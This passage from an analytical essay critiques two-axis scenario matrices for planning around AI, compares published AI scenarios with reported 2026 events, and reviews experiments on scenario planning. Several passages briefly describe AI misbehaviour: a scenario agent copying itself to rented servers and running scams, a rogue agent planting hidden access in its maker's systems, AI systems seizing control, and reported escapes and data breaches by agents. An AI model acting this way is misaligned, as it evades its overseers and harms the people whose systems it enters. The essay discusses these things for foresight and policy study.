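The group then writes one story per quadrant, which covers four of the 64 combinations. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin include every factor by giving each one's outcomes a place in one of the four storylines, but this still leaves out most of the combinations. For example, a health service might find that its plan to buy AI diagnosis does well in a world of high capability and high adoption. If the story for that quadrant includes a dozen competing suppliers, the health service won't learn how the plan would do in the same quadrant with a single supplier that doubles its prices.

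This does no harm if the other four uncertainties hardly affect the decision, because their 16 combinations are then much the same for the planner. The matrix's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how well the group ranked its uncertainties by importance.

Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-Factorial Scenarios*, accuse standard scenario planning of "systematic omission" of scenarios that may be critical. The usual procedure uses a third important factor only to replace one of the first two if it fails, never alongside them. They also object to how planners draw the axes, arguing that the two sides of a distinction should exclude each other and together cover every case. Capitalism versus socialism fails this test because feudalism is neither.

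Roth and colleagues test this on a published matrix about digital technology by Bodrožić and Adler, which crosses two styles of management with two kinds of public policy, laissez-faire and proactive. They treat each of the four ends of the axes as a separate yes-or-no factor, which gives 16 scenarios. The matrix shows four of these and doesn't mention the other 12. In one of the missing scenarios, all four factors are present, and an entrepreneurial state competes against private companies in an otherwise free market. In another, none of the four matters. Roth and colleagues call this a null scenario and recommend keeping it as a reminder of how speculative the exercise is.

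The 75% overstates the loss, because some of the missing combinations are close to contradictions. Yes-or-no factors also group very different cases together. "Not laissez-faire" covers everything from research subsidies to central planning, which is too much for one story. Roth and colleagues accept that a 2x2 is enough when its axes are sound distinctions, and mainly recommend their method for cases where a 2x2 looks too simple.

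Their test is still useful for O'Reilly's second axis. Efficiency and doing more do not exclude each other. O'Reilly's own example, Devoted Health, wants to improve the health of older Americans, and its ambitions are so large that it might need more people even if AI made it a hundred times more efficient. The axis also leaves out a world in which AI achieves neither, which a company about to sign a ten-year AI contract should probably consider.

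### Why groups choose predictable axes

A pair of axes can pass all of these tests and still teach a group nothing. Frances O'Brien taught scenario planning at Warwick Business School, and in 2004 described five common pitfalls from 15 years of courses with over 1,000 participants. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin summarise them:

- Participants kept choosing the same few factors, mostly economic ones such as interest rates and exchange rates.
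- Many wrote scenarios that were simply optimistic or pessimistic.
- They concentrated on whatever was in the news, such as terrorism, which O'Brien called "future myopia".
- They assumed without noticing that the future would resemble their own lives, for example that there would be peace.
- They presented the results in a dull way.

These are a teacher's observations of students' work, with no comparison group, and they concern scenario exercises in general, not AI. But the first four directly affect the choice of axes, and at least two are easy to recognise in AI matrices. The OECD's grid of goals has a best corner and a worst corner. The World Economic Forum and O'Reilly both cross the pace of AI with something about workers, and O'Reilly opens with that season's news about lay-offs. Jobs may well be the right subject for an employer, but a group should check that it did not choose them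 because everyone had just read about them.

O'Brien's remedies were mostly about how to run the course. Participants listed factors individually before sorting them in groups, and lecturers challenged their assumptions by asking who in the room knew somebody who could not read or write. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin sort the factors more thoroughly. In one exercise on health and education in sub-Saharan Africa, six students listed 81 factors, and one group spent about an hour moving them around a wall until they formed eight clusters. The only rule was that arrows showing cause or timing had to connect all the factors in a cluster. The cluster names then became the candidate axes.

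Wright, Cairns and Goodwin argue that this avoids the obvious axes and also rules out purely good or bad futures, because each cluster mixes good and bad outcomes. Their evidence is their own experience, not a trial. Their remedy has the same problem as O'Reilly's merged axis, because a group that treats ten factors as one cluster with two ends has to assume that all ten move together. The arrows at least show which links the group is relying on.

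They also invite outsiders, whom they call "remarkable people". For a project on low-cost flights in Europe, they would consider people who know about high-speed rail, EU governance or terrorism. Besides adding detail, these outsiders may convince the group that something it had classed as uncertain is practically settled, or the reverse, which would change which uncertainties are eligible as axes.

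### A grid or a set of frames

How much these faults matter depends on what a matrix is for, and planners disagree about that. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) found that even planners in the intuitive-logics school interpret the standard method in significantly different ways. They contrast two ways to read the matrix, as a grid and as frames, each with advantages and drawbacks, and warn that the method is harder than it looks.

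When planners use the matrix as a grid, they choose the axes first and derive the scenarios from them. Each quadrant is a region of possible futures, and the four together are supposed to cover all the possibilities. Most of the faults above are problems for this use of the matrix. It matters a great deal if one quadrant is empty, two are much more likely than the others, or each contains 16 different worlds.

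The four scenarios can be treated as frames, or contrasting ways of seeing the organisation's surroundings, with the axes serving only as a convenient way to keep them apart. In their guide to bad practice, Ramirez and colleagues describe good scenarios as alternative frames that help people challenge their assumptions. Frames do not have to cover every combination or be equally likely, and planners can discard an empty one. Ramirez and colleagues also ridicule scenarios made in a single afternoon, because people need longer to argue with others who see things differently and to decide which contrasts are useful.

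The other faults also apply to frames. A scenario built on the planner's own choices cannot test those choices, however one reads the matrix. Future myopia is, if anything, worse for frames, because a frame made from this month's headlines will not change how anyone sees the world.

A grid makes some omissions easier to spot than four freely chosen frames do. A group that has drawn capability against adoption has to write something in the box for high capability and low adoption, even if nobody would otherwise have thought of that combination.

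O'Reilly's matrix works better as a set of frames than as a grid for plotting events. It prompts a manager who has only asked how many people AI can replace to also ask what the company could do that it never could before, and that question is useful even if the axes overlap. But O'Reilly also tells readers to collect news from the future and watch for a trend, as with points on a scatter plot. On this matrix, a move to the right could mean that AI had become more capable or that employers had become quicker to use it, and readers couldn't tell which from the plot.

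## What do four quadrants leave out?

Even planners who choose their axes well leave out some futures, most often wildcards. Bishop and colleagues think a set of scenarios should range from the expected future to the wildcard, but the usual steps for building a matrix tend to remove wildcards before anyone writes the scenarios.

### How wildcards drop out

Suppose a hospital group is planning its use of AI, and someone suggests that a foreign government might order the group's AI supplier to withdraw its product. In the ranking step, this possibility gets a nine out of ten for importance but only a two for uncertainty, because everyone is fairly sure it won't happen. The price of AI software gets a seven for importance and an eight for uncertainty, so it becomes an axis instead.

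Some made-up numbers illustrate this. The price rise has a 50% chance of happening and would cost the hospitals €3 million, while the withdrawal order has a 2% chance and would cost them €100 million. Statisticians often measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event by its variance, p(1 − p), where p is its probability. The price rise has a variance of 0.25 and the order about 0.02, but the expected losses are €1.5 million and €2 million. The group has put the price rise on an axis and dropped the order, which has the larger expected loss. Intuitive-logics planners do not calculate any of this, but they get the same result whenever they take "uncertain" to mean "could easily go either way".

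A wildcard that survives the ranking also needs a cause, because an intuitive-logics scenario has to develop from present events through a chain of causes. Wright and Goodwin (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, recall workshops for a major British defence company in which participants sometimes proposed a meteor strike or an alien invasion. This requirement excludes both, but it also excludes natural disasters, malicious rumours and accidents that cause major pollution if nobody can see their causes beforehand.

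Planners write scenarios that fit the two axes they chose. They may bring back other forces as background, but rarely one they rated low for uncertainty. Wright and Goodwin warn that people find a chain of events more likely once they have imagined it step by step, and may discount possibilities outside the scenarios they wrote. According to FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present.

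Other kinds of scenario work have a similar bias. *Global Discontinuity* describes mainstream global scenario analysis as ill-suited to sudden breaks, partly because analysts rely on gradualist theories of change, favor what they can quantify, and work close to policymaking.

### Stories that stay in their own quadrants

The world can spend a few years in one quadrant and then move into another. A matrix normally leaves this out, because its four stories start from the same present, diverge, and never cross.

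Suppose a labour ministry crosses fast or slow AI progress with strong or weak demand for workers, for both 2028 and 2032. The world could be in any of the four quadrants at each date, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 paths. Only four stay in one quadrant. If progress is slow until 2028, the ministry might sensibly close its retraining centres. If progress then speeds up, the ministry is worse off than if progress had been fast all along, because then it would have kept the centres open.

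Serious Insights' *The Scenario Planning Matrix*, a practitioner's guide, has groups ask whether one of their futures could turn into another, and later list the events that might cause the change. The exercise also helps planners choose signposts. Wright and colleagues point out that several paths can lead to the same end state, so a planner who watches only for the events in the written story may miss that future if it arrives by a different route.

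A matrix of the outside world also omits how other people respond to the plan. This hardly matters to a small company. But suppose a government tests a crash programme in AI against two futures, one where its rival races and one where it holds back. The programme may look good in both, but the matrix does not show that launching it makes a race more likely.

### Five scenarios behind two axes

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is a good test of these gaps because it covers 2025 and 2026 in detail and presents its five scenarios through two variables. One is whether progress stays gradual or becomes rapid because AI automates AI research. The other is whether one dominant actor develops advanced AI or several compete.

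The Centre for Future Generations developed its AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, consulting 20 outside experts. It listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then cut them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The Centre removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them into five scenarios with two endings each.

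The paper uses morphological analysis to handle more than two dimensions. None of its published steps involves choosing two axes, so the axes were probably added afterwards to guide readers. The stories also fit the axes badly.

| Scenario | Progress | Who builds the leading systems | The two endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | Many developers, with open models close behind | Cheap, useful AI after investors lose interest; or a late breakthrough that hackers exploit |
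| Big AI | Gradual | Five American companies | A lively economy of AI agents; or companies that can threaten to cut Europe off |
| Diplomacy | Fast | Several American and Chinese companies | A licensing treaty; or a shaky US–China pause |
| Arms race | Fast | Two rival state-backed projects | War over Taiwan; or three wary blocs |
| Take-off | Fast | One American and one Chinese company, then others | Abundance under AI management; or AI systems that seize control |

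None of the main stories has a single dominant actor, and one appears only at the end of Take-off's second ending, when rival AI systems build a joint successor. Three of the five scenarios are fast, and they differ mainly in how governments behave. Neither axis covers this, so a planner who kept only the axes would miss the difference between a treaty and a war.

The stories show movement and reactions better than a plain matrix would. In Plateau's second ending, a last huge training run succeeds in 2027, after other companies have shifted to selling their existing models. In Arms race, the US starts a secret national AI project in 2026, and China quickly finds out and merges its companies' efforts.

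The Centre cut its list from 25 factors to nine, and several of those it dropped turned out to matter. They include weak security at AI companies, a public backlash, and a company crossing one of its own safety thresholds, which in theory should force it to pause. The Centre dropped them because it thought they would affect the future mainly through the nine factors it kept, not because it thought they were improbable.

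### The scenarios and the events of 2026

The scenarios are better judged by whether someone who tested a plan against them in 2025 would have been ready for what came. The Centre assigned them no likelihoods and did not offer them as predictions, so a mismatch with events is not a failed forecast.

Events in 2026 put the world in the fast half of the matrix, but they do not match any one of the fast scenarios. In Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026, but the evaluation organisation METR reported that November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. In Arms race, a company shows the White House in mid-2026 that its model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Similarly, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026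 because of a leap in hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). But in September the US announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. That is closer to Diplomacy, where a hotline between the two presidents follows a rogue-AI incident in late 2027.

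Three events of 2026 show what such a planner would have missed.

In none of the scenarios does the US government force a company to withdraw a leading model that customers already use. This happened on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The closest event in Diplomacy comes around New Year 2027, when government testers ask a company to delay an unreleased model and the company agrees. In Big AI's second ending, American companies suspend their services in Europe after a long public quarrel.

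A European hospital that took the Big AI scenario seriously would already have looked for a second supplier. But the scenario includes many months of warning, so the hospital might have budgeted for a slow migration. After the June order, it needed a backup that staff could switch to the same day.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. No company in the five scenarios stops its own training in 2025 or 2026. The closest parallel is in the Diplomacy scenario, where a safety-minded company becomes the first big developer to call for a pause in development, in February 2029. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause.

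Companies that only use OpenAI's released models had little reason to change their plans over an eleven-day halt, but a regulator had reason to. Testing a model shortly before release is too late if it can cause trouble while still in research. A careful reader of Diplomacy could have seen this risk, because its rogue agent plants hidden access points in its maker's systems months before the agent reaches the public.

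In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Diplomacy also has an AI agent that acts in other people's systems. The agent, Nova, copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before its developer and the US military shut it down. Outside researchers trace the scams to Nova before the developer notices. A health agency that read this might well have asked for a legal duty to report breaches quickly, but if it had relied on the story's dates, it would have asked more than a year too late.

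Diplomacy was therefore more useful for the kinds of event it contained than for their timing. The sample is small, and readers may disagree about whether a given event counts as a match. A plan that depends on dates, such as when to hire security staff, would have suffered more than one that depends only on which dangers exist.

### Loss of control and matrices for business

One of the Centre's ten endings is loss of control. The World Economic Forum's four quadrants, O'Reilly's four and Ingram's four futures for insurers include neither loss of control nor human extinction. Their axes or drivers were chosen to explore jobs, productivity and profits. Snyder's article for business leaders does open with agents escaping their controls.

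For most companies, leaving out extinction does no harm, because their plans can do little to prevent it. In the stress-test table, every plan gets the same terrible result in that column, so adding the column cannot change which plan comes out best.

Smaller losses of control would harm some plans much more than others. A company that gives AI agents access to its customers' records has more to lose from a misbehaving agent than one that keeps agents away from sensitive data. The Forum derived its "no-regret" advice on workflows run by agents from four scenarios in which control problems are not central.

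Governments and AI developers cannot drop the extinction column so easily, because their plans may change the probability of extinction. Suppose one plan carries a 2% chance of extinction and another a 1% chance. The two do equally badly if extinction happens, but the second is safer. A table that treats the future as independent of the plan cannot show this.

### Remedies, and how much evidence they have

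Wright and Goodwin suggest keeping a separate list of surprises, because forcing them into the scenarios would make the scenarios less coherent. Planners can brainstorm the list, ask specialists, or have one team play an adversary trying to damage the organisation. If they then filter the list by likelihood, as Wright and Goodwin propose, they may throw out the same wildcards that the scenarios left out. Crisis-management research by Pearson and colleagues, which Wright and Goodwin cite, suggests a better rule, which is to collect crises that demand different responses, as the best-prepared organisations do. A hospital would then need only one entry for suddenly losing its AI supplier, whether the cause is an export order, a bankruptcy or a cyberattack.

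Nobody can prepare for everything, and Wright and Goodwin found no method in this literature for weighing the cost of preparing against the benefit. They recommend options that an organisation can scale up or down, that diversify its business, and that it can insure. These criteria are sensible, but Wright and Goodwin do not test them.

They also propose reasoning backwards from a plan's failure:

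1. Planners state an objective, such as profit, and estimate the best and worst results they think possible.
2. They make both results more extreme and ask what could cause them.
3. If they find a plausible cause, they go further. If they don't, they write down why not and stop.
4. They work back to the causes with the largest effects and build the scenarios from those.

One example is a London taxi firm whose trade depends partly on how slow the underground is. A 30-minute train journey could hardly fall below 20 minutes within a few years, but it could become much longer if more terrorism led to bag searches. The firm might then want to add taxis quickly.

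The evidence supports one part of this method. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people thought of more causes for an event when they imagined it had already happened. Wright and Goodwin illustrate the complete procedure with the taxi firm but do not test it. The procedure still suits planning around AI well. A hospital manager who imagines that the diagnosis service stopped last Tuesday, and has to explain why, may think of an export order without having any view on American politics.

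A matrix omits how rivals and regulators will react, which planners can explore by having people play those roles. Wright and Goodwin cite a 2002 study by Green in which university students role-played six conflicts and predicted the outcomes accurately. It is unclear whether this would work for governments competing over AI, since the students had real human conflicts to imitate.

Groups can also draw several matrices, one after another. The Centre's nine factors allow 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs of axes. One useful second matrix would cross state-run AI projects with a US–China agreement to limit AI. Diplomacy has the agreement but not the projects. Arms race has the projects but not the agreement in its war ending, and both in its other ending. Take-off's main story has neither. This matrix would separate the scenarios that the speed axis groups together. The argument for using several matrices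 rests on arithmetic rather than experiments, and the method recovers only factors that somebody has already listed.

Frequent revision adds some of what the quadrants still leave out. The Centre kept updating its drafts, for example by adding a more dispersed ending to Take-off after strong Chinese open models appeared. It warns that one or two months of AI progress can change the outlook substantially. The British government rewrote its AI scenarios in 2026. But revision accounts for surprises only after they happen, and a group that revises after every headline may develop what O'Brien calls future myopia.

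### Do missing events matter?

Defenders of scenario planning reply that scenarios aren't meant to list every event. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, give three common objectives: understanding the causes behind events, challenging conventional thinking, and helping people evaluate a strategy. On this view, reading about Nova would have helped an official understand the Medicare breach faster, even though the story got the year and the victim wrong.

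This is a good reply for the first two objectives but a weaker one for the third, because planners who test a strategy against four stories find only the weaknesses those stories expose. The Centre itself tells policymakers to stress-test policies against a range of futures to find resilient ones. If a ministry had done so in 2025 and then called its policy resilient, it would have relied on a set of scenarios in which no government orders a leading model off the market.

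## Do scenarios improve decisions in experiments?

The four scenarios in a two-axis matrix leave out a great deal, but they could still be worth writing if working through them helps people choose better plans. Researchers have tested whether scenarios help in this way in a handful of experiments. The experiments concern freight, fisheries, business students and the staff of American organisations, not AI, and only some used a two-axis matrix.

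*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments that came closest to the way governments use the method. The researchers found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students. They ran their own three studies at US transport agencies, with people who knew the industry and four scenarios built by the two-axis method.

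### Freight experts and four futures

The agencies had to decide which roads, railways and ports to pay for over the next 30 years. They invited people whose knowledge they valued, such as owners of freight companies, transport executives from large firms and government planners, and told them that their views would feed into the agency's plans. Each expert went through the same steps:

1. A few days before the workshop, the expert filled in an online survey, which asked whether the agency should make each investment and how sure the expert was.
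2. The researchers assigned the expert to one scenario, at random within each type of employer, and emailed a brochure that told its story.
3. At the workshop, everyone with the same scenario watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments, vetoed one to three that seemed wasteful, and filled in the survey again.
4. After lunch, all the experts watched the videos of every scenario and heard how each group had voted. They discussed which investments were robust and filled in the survey a third time.

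The studies had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited.

At a state transport department, the experts judged 16 investments. Of the 343 judgements that Phadnis and colleagues could compare from before the workshop and at its end, 55% had changed, either in the recommendation or in the expert's confidence. But increases and decreases in confidence roughly balanced, with experts highly certain of 158 judgements before the workshop and 157 after it. At an ocean port, where experts judged 15 investments and rated their confidence on a finer scale, nearly 70% of judgements changed, but average confidence was 0.811 before and 0.814 after.

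These results are evidence against the idea that scenarios reduce experts' confidence. They are weaker evidence of how many minds the scenarios changed, because people who fill in the same survey twice rarely give identical answers. A finer scale also records smaller changes, which may partly explain why more judgements changed at the port. A control group that spent the day discussing the same investments without scenarios would have shown how much of the change the scenarios caused.

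At the transport department, experts became slightly less supportive of the investment, favouring it in 80% of judgements before the workshop and 73% after it.

The midday survey, taken when each expert had worked with only one scenario, suggests how much a single scenario can sway judgement. At the port, when experts changed their judgement of an investment that their group had voted useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When the group had voted an investment wasteful, 69% of changed judgements became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The scenario may not explain all of this difference, because the group's vote included the expert's own. An expert who came to like a rail link during the morning for other reasons could also have voted it useful. Still, the result is a reason not to give officials only one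 scenario. Someone who read only the Centre for Future Generations' Arms race scenario might well favour whatever suits an arms race.

Experts were least likely to change the judgements they were most confident in. At both sites, about 36% of the judgements held with the highest confidence changed after one scenario, compared with about three-quarters of the rest. This is partly because a judgement at the top of the scale can't become more confident. Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that experts may discount a scenario that contradicts what they already expect. If so, scenarios work least well on people with firm views, who are common in debates about AI.

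The clearest effect came from a federal transport agency, where 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. For each kind they had four options, which ranged from carrying out specific projects to simply allocating money to that kind.

| Option | Share of recommendations before | Share after all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
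| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4: Money for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The fall in option 1 amounts to about two of each expert's 13 recommendations. Phadnis and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a shift this large less than one time in a thousand, but their test treated the 351 recommendations as independent. They came from 27 people, and an expert who became more cautious would probably have changed several answers. The survey also identified the more flexible options, and the experts had just spent an afternoon discussing which investments held up in every scenario, so some may have given the answers they thought were expected.

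Flexibility also has a price, which the studies did not measure. Suppose a hospital can sign a ten-year contract with one AI supplier or renew a contract every year. These made-up figures are the savings over ten years:

| | Supplier stays ahead | Supplier falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten-year contract** | €15 million | €2 million |
| **Yearly contracts** | €12 million | €10 million |

If the supplier has a 50% chance of staying ahead, the ten-year contract saves €8.5 million on average and the yearly contracts save €11 million. If the chance is 90%, the averages are €13.7 million and €11.8 million. The two options are equal at about 73%, so a workshop that moves the hospital's managers towards yearly contracts raises their average savings if the chance is lower than that and reduces them if it is higher. The federal agency's experts became more willing to keep their options open, but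 we can't tell from the survey whether that was the right change.

### Scenarios against forecasts

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios directly with forecasts in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that had to meet several objectives despite a lot of uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many strategies. One version presented the future as scenarios and the other as forecasts.

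*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a grant description from the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions, describes the plan for the experiment. Participants would set catch limits for an imaginary fishery, knowing that scientists disagreed about how many fish could be caught each year without depleting it. The forecast version would give best-estimate probabilities, and the scenario version would give several alternative futures. The starting list of strategies would omit an adaptive one that met the conflicting objectives across a wide range of these futures. The researchers expected participants given scenarios to be more likely to find it.

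In the published results, both groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because the group with scenarios paid more attention to the worst-case futures.

This is the best experimental support for the claim that scenarios help people find robust strategies, but the scenarios helped only with choosing among options. Scenario planners often say that the method also leads people to think of options they would have missed. In this experiment the two groups searched alike, possibly because the tool was already prompting both to look widely.

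The hospital example shows why a robust choice isn't always the better one. A manager who reads a forecast that the supplier has a 90% chance of staying ahead signs the ten-year contract, while one who reads two scenarios notices that this contract might save only €2 million and signs yearly ones instead. The yearly contracts do worse on average if the 90% is right. But if the 90% comes from one side of a scientific dispute, as a best estimate of the fishery's yield would, the manager has good reason not to rely on it.

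Concrete scenarios draw attention to unlikely outcomes with large consequences, which decision-makers tend to neglect. However, they can also make those outcomes seem likelier than they are, according to a researcher's remarks in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (2023). The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran into a similar problem in scenario exercises with political experts. The fishery experiment cannot separate the two effects, because someone who overestimates the chance of a collapse would choose the same strategy as someone who sensibly insures against one.

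The experiment also tested only one kind of forecast. A forecaster can report the chance of a collapse as well as the most likely yield, and a group that saw both might have chosen more like the scenario group. Nor did the experiment test a two-axis matrix that participants had drawn themselves.

### More confident or less?

Overconfidence is the fault that scenario planners most often say they can correct. The two early experiments on whether scenarios reduce it, both with students, gave opposite results.

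Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students for ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a student might be 90% sure that a company's profit margin would be between 5% and 9%. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which means they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

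Phadnis and colleagues, who summarise both experiments, offer two possible reasons for the conflict. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students probably knew more about their subjects because they had picked their own strategic issues. Another difference is that Schoemaker measured how wide a range the students gave, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured how sure they felt about one number. A student who has read a vivid story could plausibly accept that more outcomes are possible and still feel surer of a best guess.

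A change in confidence is an improvement only if the confidence was wrong to begin with. Suppose a manager gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities. If the manager is well calibrated, about 18 of the true values will fall inside them. If only ten do, the ranges are far too narrow and scenarios that widen them are useful. If 18 already do, wider ranges just make the forecasts vaguer. Some of the forecasts that Kuhn and Sniezek collected cannot be checked this way until the 2040s.

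Schoemaker attributed the wider ranges to the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of the events in it, although it can't be, because every other detail must also be true. A story about a price war that halves profits may therefore make halved profits seem more likely, so the student widens the range to include them.

The evidence for this explanation has weakened. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they failed to reproduce Schoemaker's findings in a similar experiment. They also count the freight studies as a failure to find the effect, arguing that those studies involved writing narratives too. That seems a stretch, because the freight experts read finished stories in a brochure and did not write any, and they gave their confidence in a recommendation, not a range.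 The failed replication is the stronger evidence.

### Framing and decision style

Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, a surgeon who says that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation will probably persuade more people to have it than one who says that ten die. Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of the process, or a control group. Using scenarios reduced the framing bias, and the students who used them also rated the quality of their decisions more highly.

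Random assignment makes this one of the better-designed experiments on scenarios, and resistance to framing is a real improvement in judgement. It would be useful in AI policy, where the same system can be described as "right 95% of the time" or "wrong once in every 20 cases". The students' ratings of their own decisions are much weaker evidence, since people may think better of a decision just because they put more work into it. Meissner and Wulf also argue that random assignment makes their findings apply more widely, but Derbyshire and colleagues disagree. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it does not make students resemble executives or a classroom task resemble a strategy meeting.

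Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) tested the two-axis method with working adults in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*. They ran scenario projects at ten American organisations. In a series of workshops, participants drew a matrix and later plotted the risk and return of their organisation's main decisions in each scenario. Before and after the workshops, 170 participants filled in a survey, rating their agreement with 25 statements about how they make decisions. Their answers gave them a score from one to five for each of five decision-making styles. Another 44 people who had not taken part also filled in the survey twice.

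| Style | Scenario participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Rational (logical and systematic) | 3.78 → 2.71 | 2.97 → 2.96 |
| Intuitive (relies on hunches) | 2.91 → 4.02 | 2.68 → 2.66 |
| Dependent (seeks advice from others) | 2.85 → 3.57 | 2.89 → 2.96 |
| Avoidant (puts decisions off) | 2.36 → 1.67 | 2.31 → 2.77 |
| Spontaneous (makes snap decisions) | 2.54 → 1.85 | 3.01 → 2.94 |

These changes are very large. The intuitive score rose by about 1.5 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. Bodin and colleagues define a decision-making style as a habit, and it would be surprising if a few workshops changed a habit that much. Participants answered the second survey at the end of the scenario work, just after spending hours on imaginative stories with their colleagues, so their answers may reflect their mood at the time, and nobody checked whether the change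 lasted.

The comparison group doesn't settle the question, because its members differed from the scenario participants. Bodin and colleagues chose them for their willingness to fill in both surveys. Of those who gave their background, 41% had worked for their organisation for more than ten years, against 13% of the scenario participants, and nearly half were line workers, against 17%. They also started with a much lower rational score. Bodin and colleagues call them a control group in the results but list the lack of a control group among the study's limitations.

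Even if the shift is real, it may not be an improvement. Bodin and colleagues welcome it as a move away from linear, predictive thinking. But after the workshops, people agreed less with the statements behind the rational score, such as "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way" and others about checking facts and thinking carefully, and more with statements about trusting their instincts. Bodin and colleagues themselves trace good intuition to long experience of similar situations, which nobody has for a change from AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The drop in putting decisions off and the rise in asking for advice are easier to see as benefits.

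### What experiments can and cannot settle

Some scholars doubt that experiments are the right way to study strategy. The management theorist Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that laboratory experiments remove the complexity that determines how real organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that scenario planning is complex and that its effect depends on the organisation and the participants, but they think researchers can still test parts of it. They compare it to a disease with both social and biological causes, for which doctors can test a drug and a social programme separately, then together to see whether the combination does more than either alone.

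They also want experiments to work alongside case studies, because a case study can trace how a change came about and an experiment can check whether a suspected cause has the effect. For example, Audia and colleagues (2000) found in companies' records that past success led managers to stick to their strategy after conditions had changed. They then gave two randomly assigned groups the same task, but told one group that the company had done well so far and the other that it had done badly. The experiment confirmed that success made people stick to the old strategy. Scenario planners say they can loosen this attachment, so adding a scenario exercise to the same task would be a natural test.

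Derbyshire and colleagues say a gold-standard experiment needs random sampling, so that participants represent the people who actually make strategy, and random assignment, so that the groups are comparable. They do not think any experiment on scenario planning has met this standard. It would be hard to do within one organisation, because executives who did the exercise would talk to those who did not. Researchers can recruit and randomly assign people online, but those people work alone, whereas real scenario exercises depend on groups. Derbyshire and colleagues' ideal is an experiment inside a real company during a scenario exercise, repeated in several others. They would not expect identical results each time, but a real effect should appear to some degree in many of them.

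Even this ideal experiment would not show whether scenarios improve decisions. Derbyshire and colleagues define effectiveness as a change in how individual managers see the outside world, especially how much uncertainty they recognise. A manager could recognise far more uncertainty and then choose a worse plan. The studies above measured confidence, framing, style, and preferences for flexible or robust options, but none measured whether the decisions turned out better.

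It is hard to measure whether scenario planning leads to better outcomes. Phadnis and colleagues point out that so many other things affect how a decision turns out that nobody could say how much the planning contributed. The freight investments in their study also have a 30-year horizon, so the full results would take decades to observe. Comparing the performance of whole companies does not solve the problem, because stronger companies may be more likely to plan with scenarios.

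A simulation could test whether scenarios improve decisions. The fishery experiment already had a model that could show how each strategy fared under different conditions. Researchers could have the computer pick one set of conditions as the true future, keep it hidden, and score each participant's strategy by the catch and the surviving fish. If they repeated this over many true futures, drawn with known probabilities, they could tell whether people with scenarios did better on average, avoided more disasters, or were just more cautious than they needed to be.

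None of these studies tested whether two axes work better than another way of choosing scenarios, though the same set-up could. Bodin and colleagues would like to see such comparisons. The freight experts and the participants at the ten organisations all used a two-axis matrix. Derbyshire and colleagues note that researchers have tested few of the two dozen or so ways of building scenarios, although Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran experiments on scenario discovery. If people plan better after drawing a matrix, the cause might be the axes, reading any set of contrasting stories, or a day of discussion with well-informed strangers. An experiment would need at least one group for each explanation, plus a group given forecasts.

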